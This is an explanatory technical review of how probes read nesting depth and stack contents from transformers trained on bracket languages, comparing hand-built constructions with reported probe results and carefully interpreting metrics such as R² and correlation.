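# Probing transformers trained on bracket languages for nesting depth and stack contents

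## What are depth and stack contents, and how does a probe look for them?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind current large language models. It turns each symbol of its input into a list of numbers, called a vector, and revises these vectors layer by layer to predict the next symbol. Training sets these numbers without labeling what they represent. Probing is one way to find out. A researcher freezes the trained network, collects its vectors, and fits a small separate model, the probe, to predict a known property of the input from them. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the vectors carry information about that property.

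Strings of balanced brackets suit this method because a few lines of code can list which brackets are open at any point, so the correct answer is always known. They also matter to linguists and computer scientists because Chomsky and Schützenberger proved that simple operations on a bracket language yield any context-free language, the class that captures nested phrases and program code.

### The bracket languages

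Dyck-k is the set of correctly nested strings over k types of bracket. A string belongs to it if it is empty, or if it consists of an opener, a string of Dyck-k, the closer of the same type, and another string of Dyck-k. So `([])` is in Dyck-2 and `([)]` is not. Dyck-(k, D) contains only the Dyck-k strings in which at most D brackets are open at once. *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) introduced the bounded version as a better match for human language, where clauses embedded in the middle of other clauses rarely go more than three deep.

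A model reads such a string from left to right, and the part it has read so far is the prefix. The depth of a prefix is the number of openers in it minus the number of closers. The stack lists the types of the brackets still open, in the order they were opened. Reading an opener adds its type to the end of the stack (a push), and reading a closer removes the last entry (a pop). The last entry in the stack is the top open bracket. The table traces the prefix `( [ ] { ( )`, with three bracket types and a depth limit of 3.

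| Position | Token read | Depth | Stack | Top open bracket | Legal next tokens if D = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `(` | 1 | `(` | `(` | any opener, or `)` |
| 2 | `[` | 2 | `( [` | `[` | any opener, or `]` |
| 3 | `]` | 1 | `(` | `(` | any opener, or `)` |
| 4 | `{` | 2 | `( {` | `{` | any opener, or `}` |
| 5 | `(` | 3 | `( { (` | `(` | only `)` |
| 6 | `)` | 2 | `( {` | `{` | any opener, or `}` |

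Right after an opener, the top open bracket is the token just read. After a closer (positions 3 and 6), finding it requires memory of earlier tokens. At least half the positions in any prefix hold openers, so a probe that only copied the current token would name the top open bracket correctly at least half the time.

Some papers use a less strict language, Shuffle-k, which interleaves k balanced strings, each with its own bracket type. For example, `([)]` is legal because the round brackets and the square brackets each balance separately. Checking a Shuffle-k string requires k counters, one for each bracket type, but no record of the order in which brackets opened. In papers on Shuffle-k, a "stack" and its depth refer to one of these counters.

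### What next-token prediction demands

The training task is to predict the next token from the prefix. Hewitt and colleagues give the rules for which tokens can come next in Dyck-(k, D): the string may end only if the stack is empty, an opener is legal only if the depth is below D, and a closer is legal only if its type matches the top open bracket.

Nothing else about the stack affects which tokens can legally come next, including its exact depth and the entries below the top. With three bracket types and a depth limit of 3, there are 40 possible stacks, counting the empty one, but only seven different sets of legal next tokens. The empty stack has one set, depths 1 and 2 share three (one per top bracket), and depth 3 has another three. In Dyck-(20, 10), a language used in the experiments, about eleven trillion stacks share 41 such sets.

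The next bracket's probabilities could still depend on the exact depth if the experimenter samples the strings that way. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) draw an opener with a fixed probability q wherever both an opener and a closer are legal, and divide q evenly among the types. At position 6 of the example, each opener then has probability q/3 and `}` has 1 − q, and the same holds for every prefix with `{` on top of the stack and a depth of 1 or 2. This sampler therefore doesn't reward a model for knowing the exact depth, whereas one that made closers more likely at each deeper level would.

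The deeper entries do matter later, when the brackets above them have closed. A recurrent network compresses the whole prefix into one vector before reading on, and Hewitt and colleagues prove that this vector must distinguish all k^D full stacks, so its size must grow at least in proportion to D log k. The proof doesn't carry over to a transformer, which keeps a vector for every earlier position and can attend to those vectors later. A transformer that succeeds at the task could therefore hold the whole stack in its current vector, or hold only what the next prediction needs and retrieve the rest later.

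### The vectors that a probe reads

A transformer starts by giving each token a vector that combines its identity with information about its position. Each layer then has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part moves information between positions. For each position, it computes weights for that position and all earlier ones, then adds in a weighted average of transformed vectors from those positions. The feed-forward part works on each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total at each position the residual stream. This total is the initial vector plus the outputs of all the parts so far, though many models also rescale it along the way.

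A readout matrix with one row per token turns the model's final vector into a score for each possible next token. If the model reliably ranks the correct closer above the other closers, the matrix rows for the closers form a linear classifier for the type of the top open bracket. We should therefore expect a linear probe to find the bracket type in the last layer of an accurate model. Accurate prediction doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can recover exact depth, so finding depth is more informative.

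The networks are mostly tiny. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) train models with two layers, one attention head per layer and vectors of 16, 32 or 64 numbers. In *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn (2025) train models with one layer, four attention heads and vectors of 64 numbers on Dyck-1 and Shuffle-k.

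### The probes

Write h_t for the residual-stream vector at position t and d_t for the true depth there. For depth as a number, the usual probe is ridge regression. It predicts w·h_t + b, and chooses the weights w and the constant b to minimise

Σ_t (d_t − w·h_t − b)² + α‖w‖².

The second term penalises large weights to keep the probe from fitting noise in its training data. Sharma and colleagues set α to 1, take vectors from up to 128 positions in each of 1,000 strings, and split the data 80/20 between fitting and testing.

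For a category, such as the type of the top open bracket, the probe is logistic regression. Depth can be a category too, with one class for each level, and Singh (2026), in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, treats it this way. The probe computes f(h) = Wh + b, where W has one row for each of the C classes, and turns the scores into probabilities by

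p(c) = exp(f(h)_c) / Σ_j exp(f(h)_j).

Fitting the classifier minimises the average of −log p(correct class). Ridge regression predicts depth well only if depth grows roughly evenly along some straight line through the vector space. A classifier can also recover depths that lie along an arc, which is how one hand-built transformer stores them.

A nonlinear probe replaces the single matrix with a small feed-forward network, such as W₂ ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Tiwari and colleagues try probes ranging from a linear one to a six-layer network with 128 units per hidden layer. A bigger probe can find information encoded in more complex ways, but it can also compute an answer that the model never computed, which is one reason to prefer linear probes. Another is that the transformer's own layers read the residual stream through linear maps, as Elhage and colleagues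 point out, so the next layer could directly read what a linear probe finds.

The distance probe tests for the shape of the whole nesting structure. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, designed it for English sentences. It learns a matrix B such that the squared length of B(h_i − h_j) approximates the number of steps between words i and j in the sentence's parse tree. Fitting minimises the average absolute difference between the two over all word pairs. For brackets, Sharma and colleagues set the distance between a closer and its matching opener to 2. This is consistent with a tree in which each matched pair is a node with its two brackets as leaves. In such a tree, the `(` at position 1 of the example is three steps from the `[` at position 2.

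Sharma and colleagues fit the plain length, while Hewitt and Manning fit its square. Squared lengths can reproduce any tree exactly. If each edge is a step of length 1 along its own perpendicular axis, the squared distance between two nodes equals the number of edges between them. Plain lengths often can't reproduce a tree, for example when a node has three neighbours, each one step from it and two steps from one another. Two neighbours can be two steps apart only if the node sits exactly halfway between them, which leaves no place for the third. Hewitt and Manning found that the squared version consistently worked better in practice. A mediocre score for a plain-length probe may therefore come partly from the geometry, even if the vectors hold all the information.

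### Reading the scores

Accuracy is the share of positions at which a probe names the right class. Pearson correlation, written r, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely predictions and true values follow a straight line, whatever the slope and starting point of that line (a negative slope makes r negative). R squared compares the probe's errors with those of a constant guess:

R² = 1 − Σ(d_t − prediction_t)² / Σ(d_t − mean depth)².

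A perfect probe has an R² of 1. Under the definition in scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.r2_score*, a probe that always predicts the mean scores 0, and a worse probe scores below 0, with no lower limit.

These scores can differ widely for the same predictions. In the running example, the depths are 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 2, with a mean of 1.83, and the squared deviations from that mean add up to 2.83. If a probe's output is one level too high every time (2, 3, 2, 3, 4, 3), its correlation with the true depths is 1, but its accuracy is zero. Its squared errors add up to 6, so its R² is 1 − 6/2.83, or −1.12. A probe that outputs 2 for every input has 50% accuracy and an R² of −0.06.

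Both problems occur in practice. Sharma and colleagues fitted a depth probe on strings no deeper than 4 and tested it on strings that reach 8 or more. The correlation was 0.38 and R² was −1.00, which means the squared error was twice that of always guessing the test set's mean depth. They prefer to report the correlation because average depth rises from about 1 in the training strings to about 5 in the test strings, and this shift dominates R². The correlation is a fair measure of whether any information about depth remains. But r² is only 0.14, so even with the best linear rescaling, the predictions would account for about 14% of the variation in depth.

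A probe's accuracy is misleading when most positions are shallow. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports that, on real Python code, a probe already predicted bracket depth with 85.9% accuracy at the input layer of Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model. Most of the code was barely nested, so a probe could score well by guessing shallow depths.

### Three claims that a good score can't settle alone

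The weakest claim about a quantity is that it is decodable, meaning that a probe predicts it on held-out strings better than stated baselines do. In the running example, a depth classifier would have to beat 50% accuracy, because always answering 2 is correct half the time.

A probe can succeed even if training did not put the quantity there, because a network with random weights also preserves much of the information in its input. Hewitt and Manning ran their distance probe on English vectors that had passed through an untrained recurrent layer. It recovered 59.8% of the links in the parse trees, compared with 77.0% for the trained version and 48.9% for linking each word to its neighbour. Depth is especially prone to this problem because it is a plain count, and an untrained attention layer that averages over all preceding tokens comes close to counting. Researchers therefore compare probe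 results with those from untrained networks and randomised labels.

The strongest claim is that the model uses the quantity to make its predictions. Tiwari and colleagues explicitly decline to base this claim on their probes. Testing it requires changing or deleting the information inside the running network and seeing whether its predictions change. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) reports such a test on a large pretrained language model, using strings with four bracket types. The experiment deletes a 24-dimensional subspace that encodes whether each stack slot is occupied and by which bracket type. Accuracy on closing brackets falls from 61.4% to 14.8%, while deleting random subspaces of the same size leaves it between 58.4% and 62.6%. So the model relies on something in that subspace. But the deletion removes the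 depth, the top open bracket and the deeper entries together, and losing the top open bracket alone might account for the whole drop.

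## What do hand-built transformers predict that probes will find?

To prove that transformers can handle a bracket language, theorists write out weights that do so. Each weight has a known purpose, so we can work out what a probe would find at each layer before training anything. The proofs show only that these networks exist. As Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) point out in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, nothing guarantees that training will produce them.

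Three designs handle Dyck-(k, D), and each stores different information in the residual stream. Depth lookup counts the depth and uses it to find the top open bracket. Pair matching cancels matched brackets from the inside out. Slot counting keeps a separate tally for every depth and bracket type. The example is again the prefix `( [ ] { ( )`, with three bracket types and a depth limit of 3.

### Depth lookup

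*Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (Yao, Peng and colleagues, 2021) proves that a two-layer transformer can generate Dyck-(k, D), meaning that some fixed threshold separates the probabilities of legal next tokens from those of illegal ones. Each token's initial vector has four parts: a binary code for the bracket type, a bit that is 1 for openers and 0 for closers, the position i divided by the string length n, and two empty slots for the depth.

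In the first attention layer, each position attends equally to itself and every earlier position. Openers contribute +1 and closers −1, so the average at position i is the depth divided by i. The feed-forward layer then turns this fraction into a pair of numbers that depends only on the depth. The table leaves out the start marker that Yao and colleagues put before each string.

| Position | Token | Depth | Depth ÷ position | Depth vector |
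|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `(` | 1 | 1 | (0.97, 0.24) |
| 2 | `[` | 2 | 1 | (0.83, 0.55) |
| 3 | `]` | 1 | 1/3 | (0.97, 0.24) |
| 4 | `{` | 2 | 1/2 | (0.83, 0.55) |
| 5 | `(` | 3 | 3/5 | (0.55, 0.83) |
| 6 | `)` | 2 | 1/3 | (0.83, 0.55) |

Positions 3 and 6 both give 1/3, although their depths are 1 and 2. Positions 1 and 2 also share a fraction but differ in depth. Over the six positions, the correlation between the fraction and the depth is about −0.09. Recovering the depth requires multiplying the fraction by the position, and a linear probe can only add weighted inputs. Between the first attention layer and the first feed-forward layer, a linear probe can therefore recover depth at any single position, where the divisor is constant, but not across positions.

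*The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of hand-built designs, describes a Dyck-1 recogniser that checks only the sign of this fraction. A negative value means that a closer came too early. If that never happens and the final value is zero, the string is balanced. The sign is also enough for predicting the next token in Dyck-1, since a closer is legal exactly when the fraction is positive. A model trained on Dyck-1 could therefore predict perfectly without separating depth from position.

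With several bracket types, the lookup needs the depth itself. Yao and colleagues place each depth d on a quarter circle, at the angle

θ(d) = arctan(d / (D + 2 − d)).

The network first computes d/i and (D + 2 − d)/i, using 1/i as a further input that an extra attention head or position code can supply. If these two numbers are plotted as coordinates, all prefixes of the same depth lie on one ray from the origin, with later positions closer to the origin. Layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a fixed size, then moves every point along its ray to the same circle, which removes the information about position. It also subtracts the mean, so the network stores each number together with its negative to keep the mean at zero.

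For D = 3, depths 0 to 3 lie on a circle at about 0°, 14°, 34° and 56°. A linear classifier can identify the depth perfectly, because a straight line can separate any one point on a circle from the others. Ridge regression has to fit a linear function to points on an arc, but it loses very little accuracy. With D = 10 and all eleven depths equally common, the best linear fit has an R² above 0.99. Both standard probes should therefore find depth after the first layer.

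The way depth is encoded matters more for deleting it than for reading it. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, restate the algorithm with orthogonal depth vectors, one for each depth. A linear probe can read this code perfectly too, but erasing depth requires removing D directions, compared with two for the quarter circle. Deleting a single probe direction would leave much of the information in place.

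In the second attention layer, position i compares itself with every position j up to and including i, using the score

20D² (depth vector at i · depth vector at j) + j/n + 2 × (opener bit at j).

The large first term favours positions at the same depth, the last term favours openers, and j/n breaks ties in favour of the latest position. At position 6, with n = 6, the `{` at position 4 scores highest, at 182.67, and it is the top open bracket. The `[` at position 2 scores 182.33, the `)` at position 6 scores 181, and all the others score below 172. This works for every prefix because a bracket can open at a given depth only after the previous one at that depth has closed. If the stack is empty, the highest-scoring position is the start marker, which counts as an opener at depth 0.

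Yao and colleagues call the network a soft-attention one, but this head uses hard attention, where the highest score gets all the weight. The scores above are close enough that ordinary softmax attention would give `{` only 52% of the weight and `[` 38%. A real transformer can approximate hard attention by multiplying all the scores by a large factor. If training doesn't sharpen attention this much, we should expect traces of brackets that have already closed, especially those that were once at the current depth.

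After this layer, position 6 holds its own earlier vector plus a copy of the vector from position 4. A linear probe can now read the type of the top open bracket, because a linear classifier can separate any one binary code from the others. The `(` at position 1 is also still open, but position 6 has received no information about it. If the sampler draws types independently, a probe at position 6 for this lower stack entry could do no better than guess among the three types. The network doesn't need that entry until `{` closes, when the depth falls to 1 and the same lookup finds the `(`.

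The last feed-forward layer produces the code for the legal closer and a bit for whether an opener is legal. In the paper's version, this layer drops the depth vector, so the only readable information about depth is whether it has reached the limit. A standard transformer would keep depth in the residual stream to the end unless some component cancelled it, even though the lookup that used it is already finished.

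The memory bound is O(log k) numbers per token in each layer, at O(log n) bits each, which is about enough to tell n positions apart. A recurrent network needs memory proportional to D log k, but a full stack in Dyck-(20, 10) takes only 43 bits, and the nine numbers that describe a token after the first layer could hold that much at five bits each. The deeper entries are missing only because the algorithm never fetches them.

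Yao and colleagues also extend the design to unlimited depth by replacing D with n in the angle formula. Shallow depths then have nearly the same angle. In a string of 100 tokens, depths 0 to 3 lie within two degrees of one another, so a linear probe would need very large weights to tell them apart, and ridge regression penalizes large weights.

### Pair matching

Yao and colleagues' other network recognises complete strings of Dyck-(k, D) and uses D + 1 layers. Each token carries its type, an opener bit and its position, plus a match bit and an error bit that both start at 0. In each of the first D layers, one attention head finds the nearest unmatched token to the left and another finds the nearest to the right. The feed-forward layer then compares each opener with the token on its right and each closer with the token on its left. If the two are an opener and a closer of the same type,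 it sets the match bit. If their types differ, it sets the error bit. The final layer checks whether any token has an error or is still unmatched.

Yang and colleagues write out the smallest interesting case, with one bracket type and a depth limit of 2. Each bracket has an "active bit" that starts at 1 and drops to 0 when the bracket is matched. The first step cancels adjacent pairs, and the second cancels pairs that have become adjacent as a result. For Dyck-(k, D), they add the bracket types and repeat the step D times.

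Suppose the network runs on the example prefix, without an end marker. The first layer matches `[` with `]` and also matches the second `(` with `)`. The match bits at positions 1 to 6 are then 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, and the later layers don't change them. The two unmatched tokens, the `(` at position 1 and the `{` at position 4, make up the stack. But this information is spread across the prefix, one bit per token. The vector at position 6 encodes only that its own bracket is matched. A probe that reads one vector at a time would find neither the depth nor the stack.

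Nor does the layer at which a bracket finds its partner reveal its depth. Completing the example gives `([]{()})`:

| Opener | Depth | Layer that matches it |
|---|---|---|
| `(` at position 1 | 1 | 3 |
| `[` at position 2 | 2 | 1 |
| `{` at position 4 | 2 | 2 |
| `(` at position 5 | 3 | 1 |

The layer where a bracket pair is matched depends on how many levels are nested inside the pair, whereas the pair's depth depends on how many levels surround it. The two openers at depth 2 are matched in different layers, and two openers at different depths are matched in the same layer.

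The top open bracket appears briefly inside a layer. In the second layer, the left-hand head at position 6 skips the cancelled pair and returns the vector of `{`. The feed-forward layer uses this vector for its check and then discards it, so a probe placed between attention and the feed-forward layer would find the bracket's type, but a probe at the end of the second layer would not. When more pairs have to cancel first, the top open bracket appears in a later layer.

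An appendix by Yao and colleagues gives a D-layer version for next-token prediction. It adds a token at the end of the prefix to stand for the one to be generated, and records on that token its depth and the type of the first open bracket it matches. A linear probe on the final layer would recover both, because the depth is stored as a number. The construction still doesn't record the remaining stack entries.

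Most of the transformers that researchers probe on brackets couldn't use this algorithm as it stands. They have a causal mask, which stops positions from attending to later ones. The vector at position 2 is therefore final before the closer at position 3 arrives, and a match bit there can't change. Yao and colleagues' next-token version keeps the head that looks to the right, so it has to recompute all the vectors whenever the prefix grows. Pair matching is a more realistic prediction for networks that process the whole string at once. It also stores more numbers per token than depth lookup, with O(log k) per layer and O(D log k) over all the layers, compared with O(log k) in total for depth lookup.

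### Slot counting

Altabaa and colleagues write their solution for Dyck-(k, D) in C-RASP, a small programming language that compiles into causal transformers. A C-RASP program can move information between positions only by counting how many positions so far meet some condition. Each count becomes an attention head that gives all positions equal weight and returns the fraction that meet the condition. Unlike in depth lookup, attention in this design therefore never singles out a particular bracket.

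The program starts by counting openers and closers to get the depth, and sets one true-or-false value for each possible depth. It then labels every bracket with the stack slot that it fills or empties. An opener that brings the depth to d fills slot d, and a closer that brings it down to d − 1 empties slot d. Finally, for every slot and every bracket type, the program keeps one running count of openers and another of closers. For the example, after position 6, the counts are:

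| Slot and type | Openers | Closers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot 1, `(` | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Slot 2, `[` | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Slot 2, `{` | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Slot 3, `(` | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The other five combinations | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The non-zero differences are `(` in slot 1 and `{` in slot 2, which together give the whole stack. This holds for any prefix of a valid string, because openers and closers alternate within a slot. The program only checks whether any closer count exceeds the matching opener count, which would mean that a closer has the wrong type. It never subtracts the counts, but a linear probe can, because subtraction is a linear operation.

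The compiled network stores fractions, so each difference of 1 becomes 1/6 at position 6 and would be 1/600 at position 600. A probe for a slot's type only has to find the largest of k differences, and dividing them all by the same number doesn't change which one is largest. Telling an occupied slot from an empty one is harder, because at position i the probe must separate 1/i from zero. If a trained network worked this way, noise should make the deeper entries harder to read towards the end of long strings. Depth would be easy to read everywhere because of the true-or-false values.

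The top open bracket is harder to read than a fixed slot because its slot changes with the depth. A linear probe can still read it if the probe's weights double from one slot to the next (2 for slot 1, 4 for slot 2, 8 for slot 3). Each type's score is the sum of the weights of the slots it occupies. The top slot outweighs all the slots below it combined, so the top bracket's type scores highest. In the example, `(` scores 2 and `{` scores 4. With ten slots, the largest weight is 512 times the smallest, and a probe trained with a penalty on large weights might not learn this solution. A network that predicts the next token has to select the slot at the current depth, and once a feed-forward layer has done that, an ordinary probe will find the type easily.

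The full program needs three rounds of counting, but the third only adds up the violations found so far. Predicting the next token of a valid prefix takes two rounds, so a two-layer transformer could use either slot counting or depth lookup. The two methods differ in width. Slot counting takes a number of channels proportional to kD, which means 400 counts for Dyck-(20, 10). A network with vectors of 32 numbers can't give each count its own coordinate, though it could fit the sixteen counts needed for two bracket types and a depth limit of 4. A more compact version could store a five-digit code for the type in each slot, but Dyck-(20, 10) would still need 50 numbers. Slot counting also depends on the depth limit, and Altabaa and colleagues note that no C-RASP program recognises Dyck-2 without one.

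### What a probe should find in each case

In the table, "readable" means a linear probe on the vector at the current position can recover the quantity across all positions. The fourth column refers only to positions after a closer, because after an opener the top open bracket is the current token.

| Construction | Where the probe reads | Depth | Type of top open bracket | Deeper entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
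| Depth lookup | After attention, layer 1 | No, only depth ÷ position | No | No |
| Depth lookup | End of layer 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Depth lookup | After attention, layer 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Depth lookup | End of layer 2 | Only if the residual stream keeps it | Yes | No |
| Pair matching, complete strings | End of any layer | No | No, only between attention and feed-forward | No, spread over earlier positions |
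| Pair matching, next token | Added token, last layer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Slot counting | End of layer 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Slot counting | After attention, layer 2 | Yes | Yes, but with steeply growing weights | Yes, fading with position |
| Slot counting, next token | End of layer 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes, fading with position |

Depth lookup and slot counting allow exactly the same next tokens after every valid prefix, so even perfect accuracy on the task doesn't show which one a network uses. Accurate depth probing doesn't either, because both networks compute depth in the first layer. The most informative target is the stack entry just below the top, because a probe can read it under slot counting but is at chance under depth lookup.

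A failed probe for that entry would be good evidence against slot counting if the same probe can read the top entry. A successful probe would be weaker evidence against lookup, because training doesn't penalise a network for carrying information it doesn't use. A trained model could look up the top open bracket by depth and still hold some record of the brackets beneath it.

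## How accurately can depth be read at each position?

Depth lookup and slot counting both compute depth in the first layer, in a form a linear probe can read. Some trained transformers come very close to this, but in others a probe recovers depth only roughly. Researchers first looked for depth in recurrent networks. In *On the Practical Ability of Recurrent Neural Networks to Recognize Hierarchical Languages*, Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020) read depth with 100% accuracy from a recurrent network (an LSTM) trained on Dyck-2, and predicted its stack entries down to depth 10.

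Three sets of experiments on transformers give very different scores. Width here means how many numbers each vector contains.

| Source | Network | Language | Training target | Layer probed | Linear probe's score for depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Refit the Probe* | 4 layers, width 128 | Dyck-2, depth up to 10 | Current depth | Every layer | 99.2% accuracy after layer 1 |
| Sharma and colleagues | 2 layers, width 64 | Dyck-(20, 10) | Next token | Last | Correlation 0.67, R² 0.44 |
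| Tiwari and colleagues | 1 layer, width 64 | Dyck-1 and Shuffle-k | Legal next tokens | Last | At least 48.8% accuracy on Dyck-1 and 85.8% on Shuffle-6 |

### Networks trained to output depth

The highest scores come from *Refit the Probe*, which trains transformers on 50,000 Dyck-2 strings of 40 tokens each. The string generator opens a bracket with probability 0.55 and closes one with probability 0.45, unless the depth limit or the need to close every bracket by the end of the string leaves only one option. The network learns to output the current depth at every position, as one of eleven classes from 0 to 10.

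The probe is a logistic regression, fitted separately for each layer. After the first layer, it predicts the correct depth at 99.2% of positions, averaged over four training runs, and after the third it makes almost no errors. Guessing from the position alone would be right about 24% of the time.

High accuracy in the last layer is expected, because the network's output layer is itself a linear classifier for depth. The first-layer score is more informative, since the network could have spread the calculation over all four layers. The same probe also has to work at every position, so it couldn't succeed just by reading depth ÷ position. The first layer must therefore do most of the conversion that the feed-forward layer does in depth lookup. The probe is already nearly perfect at the first checkpoint, after 195 training steps, when the network has seen only about half of its training strings.

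### Networks trained to predict the next token

Predicting the next token requires much less information about depth. Depth affects which tokens are legal only when it is zero or at the limit, and the program that Sharma and colleagues use to sample strings also ignores the exact depth between those extremes. A network could therefore predict as well as possible even if its final vector didn't distinguish depth 3 from depth 7.

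Their main probe is a ridge regression on the last layer. On ordinary strings, its predictions have a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth, an R² of 0.44 and a mean squared error of 0.60. The probe is typically off by about three quarters of a level (the square root of 0.60 is 0.77). The correlation levels off within the first 5,000 of 500,000 training steps, by which time the network is close to its best accuracy on the task.

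An error of 0.77 levels is large here because the true depths vary little. R² compares the squared error with the variance of the true depths, so that variance works out to 0.60 / (1 − 0.44), or about 1.07. Always guessing the mean depth would be off by only about one level. That spread is surprisingly narrow for a language with a depth limit of 10. Of the 1,000 strings in the probing set, 288 reach depth 8 or more, and the same calculation for those strings gives a variance of about 8. The R² of 0.44 therefore probably describes the shorter or shallower strings and not the whole set.

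This matters when comparing the main network with four others that Sharma and colleagues trained on harder languages, where R² is much higher. The last column below gives the depth variance at which each probe's typical error would also be 0.77 levels.

| Language | R² for depth | Variance for the same typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Dyck-(20, 18) | 0.887 | 5.3 |
| Dyck-(30, 14) | 0.846 | 3.9 |
| Dyck-(40, 10) | 0.711 | 2.1 |
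| Dyck-(40, 18) | 0.716 | 2.1 |

If depths in the test strings vary more than this, the probe makes larger errors than the main network's probe, despite its higher R². They probably do, since the variance is already about 8 in the deeper strings of Dyck-(20, 10). The higher scores are therefore weak evidence that these networks encode depth more precisely.

Sharma and colleagues observe that R² falls as the number of bracket types grows. The fairest comparison is between Dyck-(20, 18) and Dyck-(40, 18), because they have the same depth limit. R² falls from 0.887 to 0.716 between them. However, each harder language has only one training run in this comparison. The main network also doesn't fit the pattern, since it has the lowest R² with only 20 bracket types. It was trained on 10,000 strings, compared with 200,000 for each of the others.

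When computed separately for each part of a string, the correlation stays around 0.40 to 0.45 from beginning to end, so no part is much harder to read than the rest. These values are all below the overall correlation of 0.67. One likely reason is that balanced strings begin and end at shallow depths, so a probe that can only tell the ends of a string from the middle gains some correlation when all positions are pooled, but not when each part is scored separately.

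Distances between brackets are harder to read than depth. On ordinary strings, the distance probe has a correlation of 0.35 and an R² of −0.17, so always guessing the average distance would give a smaller squared error. As explained earlier, fitting plain instead of squared lengths may account for some of the poor fit.

Distance also requires more information than depth. In the prefix `( [ ] { ( )`, the depth is 2 at positions 2, 4 and 6, but the `[` at position 2 is four steps from the `{` at position 4, which is three steps from the `)` at position 6. The difference depends on which brackets closed in between, which can't be determined from depth alone. Depth still gives some information about distance, because brackets at very different depths must be far apart in the tree. A correlation of 0.35 could therefore arise even if the vectors don't represent the tree.

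### Counting several bracket types at once

Tiwari and colleagues probe one-layer networks on Shuffle-k, the interleaved strings that require only counting. Shuffle-1 is the same as Dyck-1. With two bracket types, interleaving `(())` and `[]` can give `([(]))`:

| Position | Token | Depth of round brackets | Depth of square brackets | Legal closers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `(` | 1 | 0 | `)` |
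| 2 | `[` | 1 | 1 | `)` and `]` |
| 3 | `(` | 2 | 1 | `)` and `]` |
| 4 | `]` | 2 | 0 | `)` |
| 5 | `)` | 1 | 0 | `)` |
| 6 | `)` | 0 | 0 | none |

An opener is always legal, and a closer is legal exactly when the depth for its type is above zero. Shuffle-6 therefore has 2⁶ = 64 possible sets of legal next tokens. To predict the correct set, the network has to compute which of the six depths are zero, but not how large the others are.

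The probes are classifiers on the last layer, and each predicts the exact depth for one bracket type. Since the network's own readout is linear, a linear probe should at least distinguish zero depth from non-zero depth. Singh, using the same setup on strings of 2 to 50 tokens, lists linear-probe selectivities of 48.8% for Dyck-1, 68.7% for one bracket type in Shuffle-2, 83.6% for one in Shuffle-4 and 85.8% for one in Shuffle-6. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy minus a control probe's accuracy, so the accuracy itself must be at least this high.

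Accuracy probably rises with k because each bracket type's depth stays closer to zero, not because networks count more precisely when they have more to count. A 50-token string can reach depth 25 in Dyck-1. In Shuffle-6, six bracket types share those 50 tokens, which leaves each type with about four pairs on average, so its depth is rarely far from zero. Training rewards the network for tracking whether each depth is zero, and that information alone is enough for the probe to be right in a large share of cases.

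### Do nonlinear probes find more?

In networks trained to output depth, nonlinear probes are only slightly more accurate than linear ones. *Refit the Probe* compares its linear probe with a small feed-forward network with 256 hidden units. After the first transformer layer, the linear probe scores 99.21% and the nonlinear one 99.96%. This 0.75-point gap is the largest among the layers chosen for the comparison, which also covers other tasks and architectures.

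After one layer, the linear probe is wrong at about one position in 127, and the nonlinear probe at about one in 2,500. The gap is small in percentage points, but it accounts for nearly all of the linear probe's errors. Almost all the information about depth is therefore present after one layer, but a linear probe can't use a small part of it. After the second layer, the linear probe reaches about 99.9% accuracy.

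The gap between nonlinear and linear probes is larger at first in Mamba, a network that updates a running state instead of using attention. The nonlinear probe beats the linear one by 6.05 points after the first layer, but by only 0.06 points after the second. Mamba seems to hold depth in a partly nonlinear form before making it linear.

Sharma and colleagues vary only the linear probe for the next-token networks trained on Dyck-(20, 10). They raise the ridge penalty from 1 to 1,000, and they also fit probes to the vectors' principal components, the directions along which the vectors vary most. A probe fitted to only the top ten components has an R² of 0.08, compared with 0.44 for one fitted to the full vector. Most of the readable information about depth therefore lies outside the ten directions of greatest variation.

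These tests don't show whether the vectors encode depth more exactly in a nonlinear form. For example, the vectors might encode depth divided by position, which a nonlinear probe could multiply by position to recover depth. Fitting a small feed-forward probe to the same vectors would test this.

### Longer and deeper strings

Sharma and colleagues also test whether a probe fitted on short or shallow strings works on longer or deeper ones. For length, they fit it on strings of up to 64 tokens and test it on strings of at least 128. For depth, they use the split described earlier, fitting the probe on strings no deeper than 4 and testing it on strings that reach 8 or more.

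| Quantity | Test strings | Correlation | R² | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Ordinary | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.8 levels |
| Depth | Longer | 0.18 | −2.20 | 4.8 levels |
| Depth | Deeper | 0.38 | −1.00 | 4.0 levels |
| Distance | Ordinary | 0.35 | −0.17 | 1.2 steps |
| Distance | Longer | 0.18 | −1.98 | 6.4 steps |
| Distance | Deeper | 0.19 | −1.18 | 4.3 steps |

On longer strings, even the best linear rescaling of the depth predictions would explain only about 3% of the variation in true depth. None of the ridge penalties or principal-component probes raises R² above zero on either shifted test.

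Length and depth are hard to separate in the length test. The R² and squared error imply that depth has a variance of about 7 in the longer strings, compared with 8 in the deeper strings and 1 in the ordinary ones. The longer strings therefore also contain depths that are rare or absent in the strings used to fit the probe.

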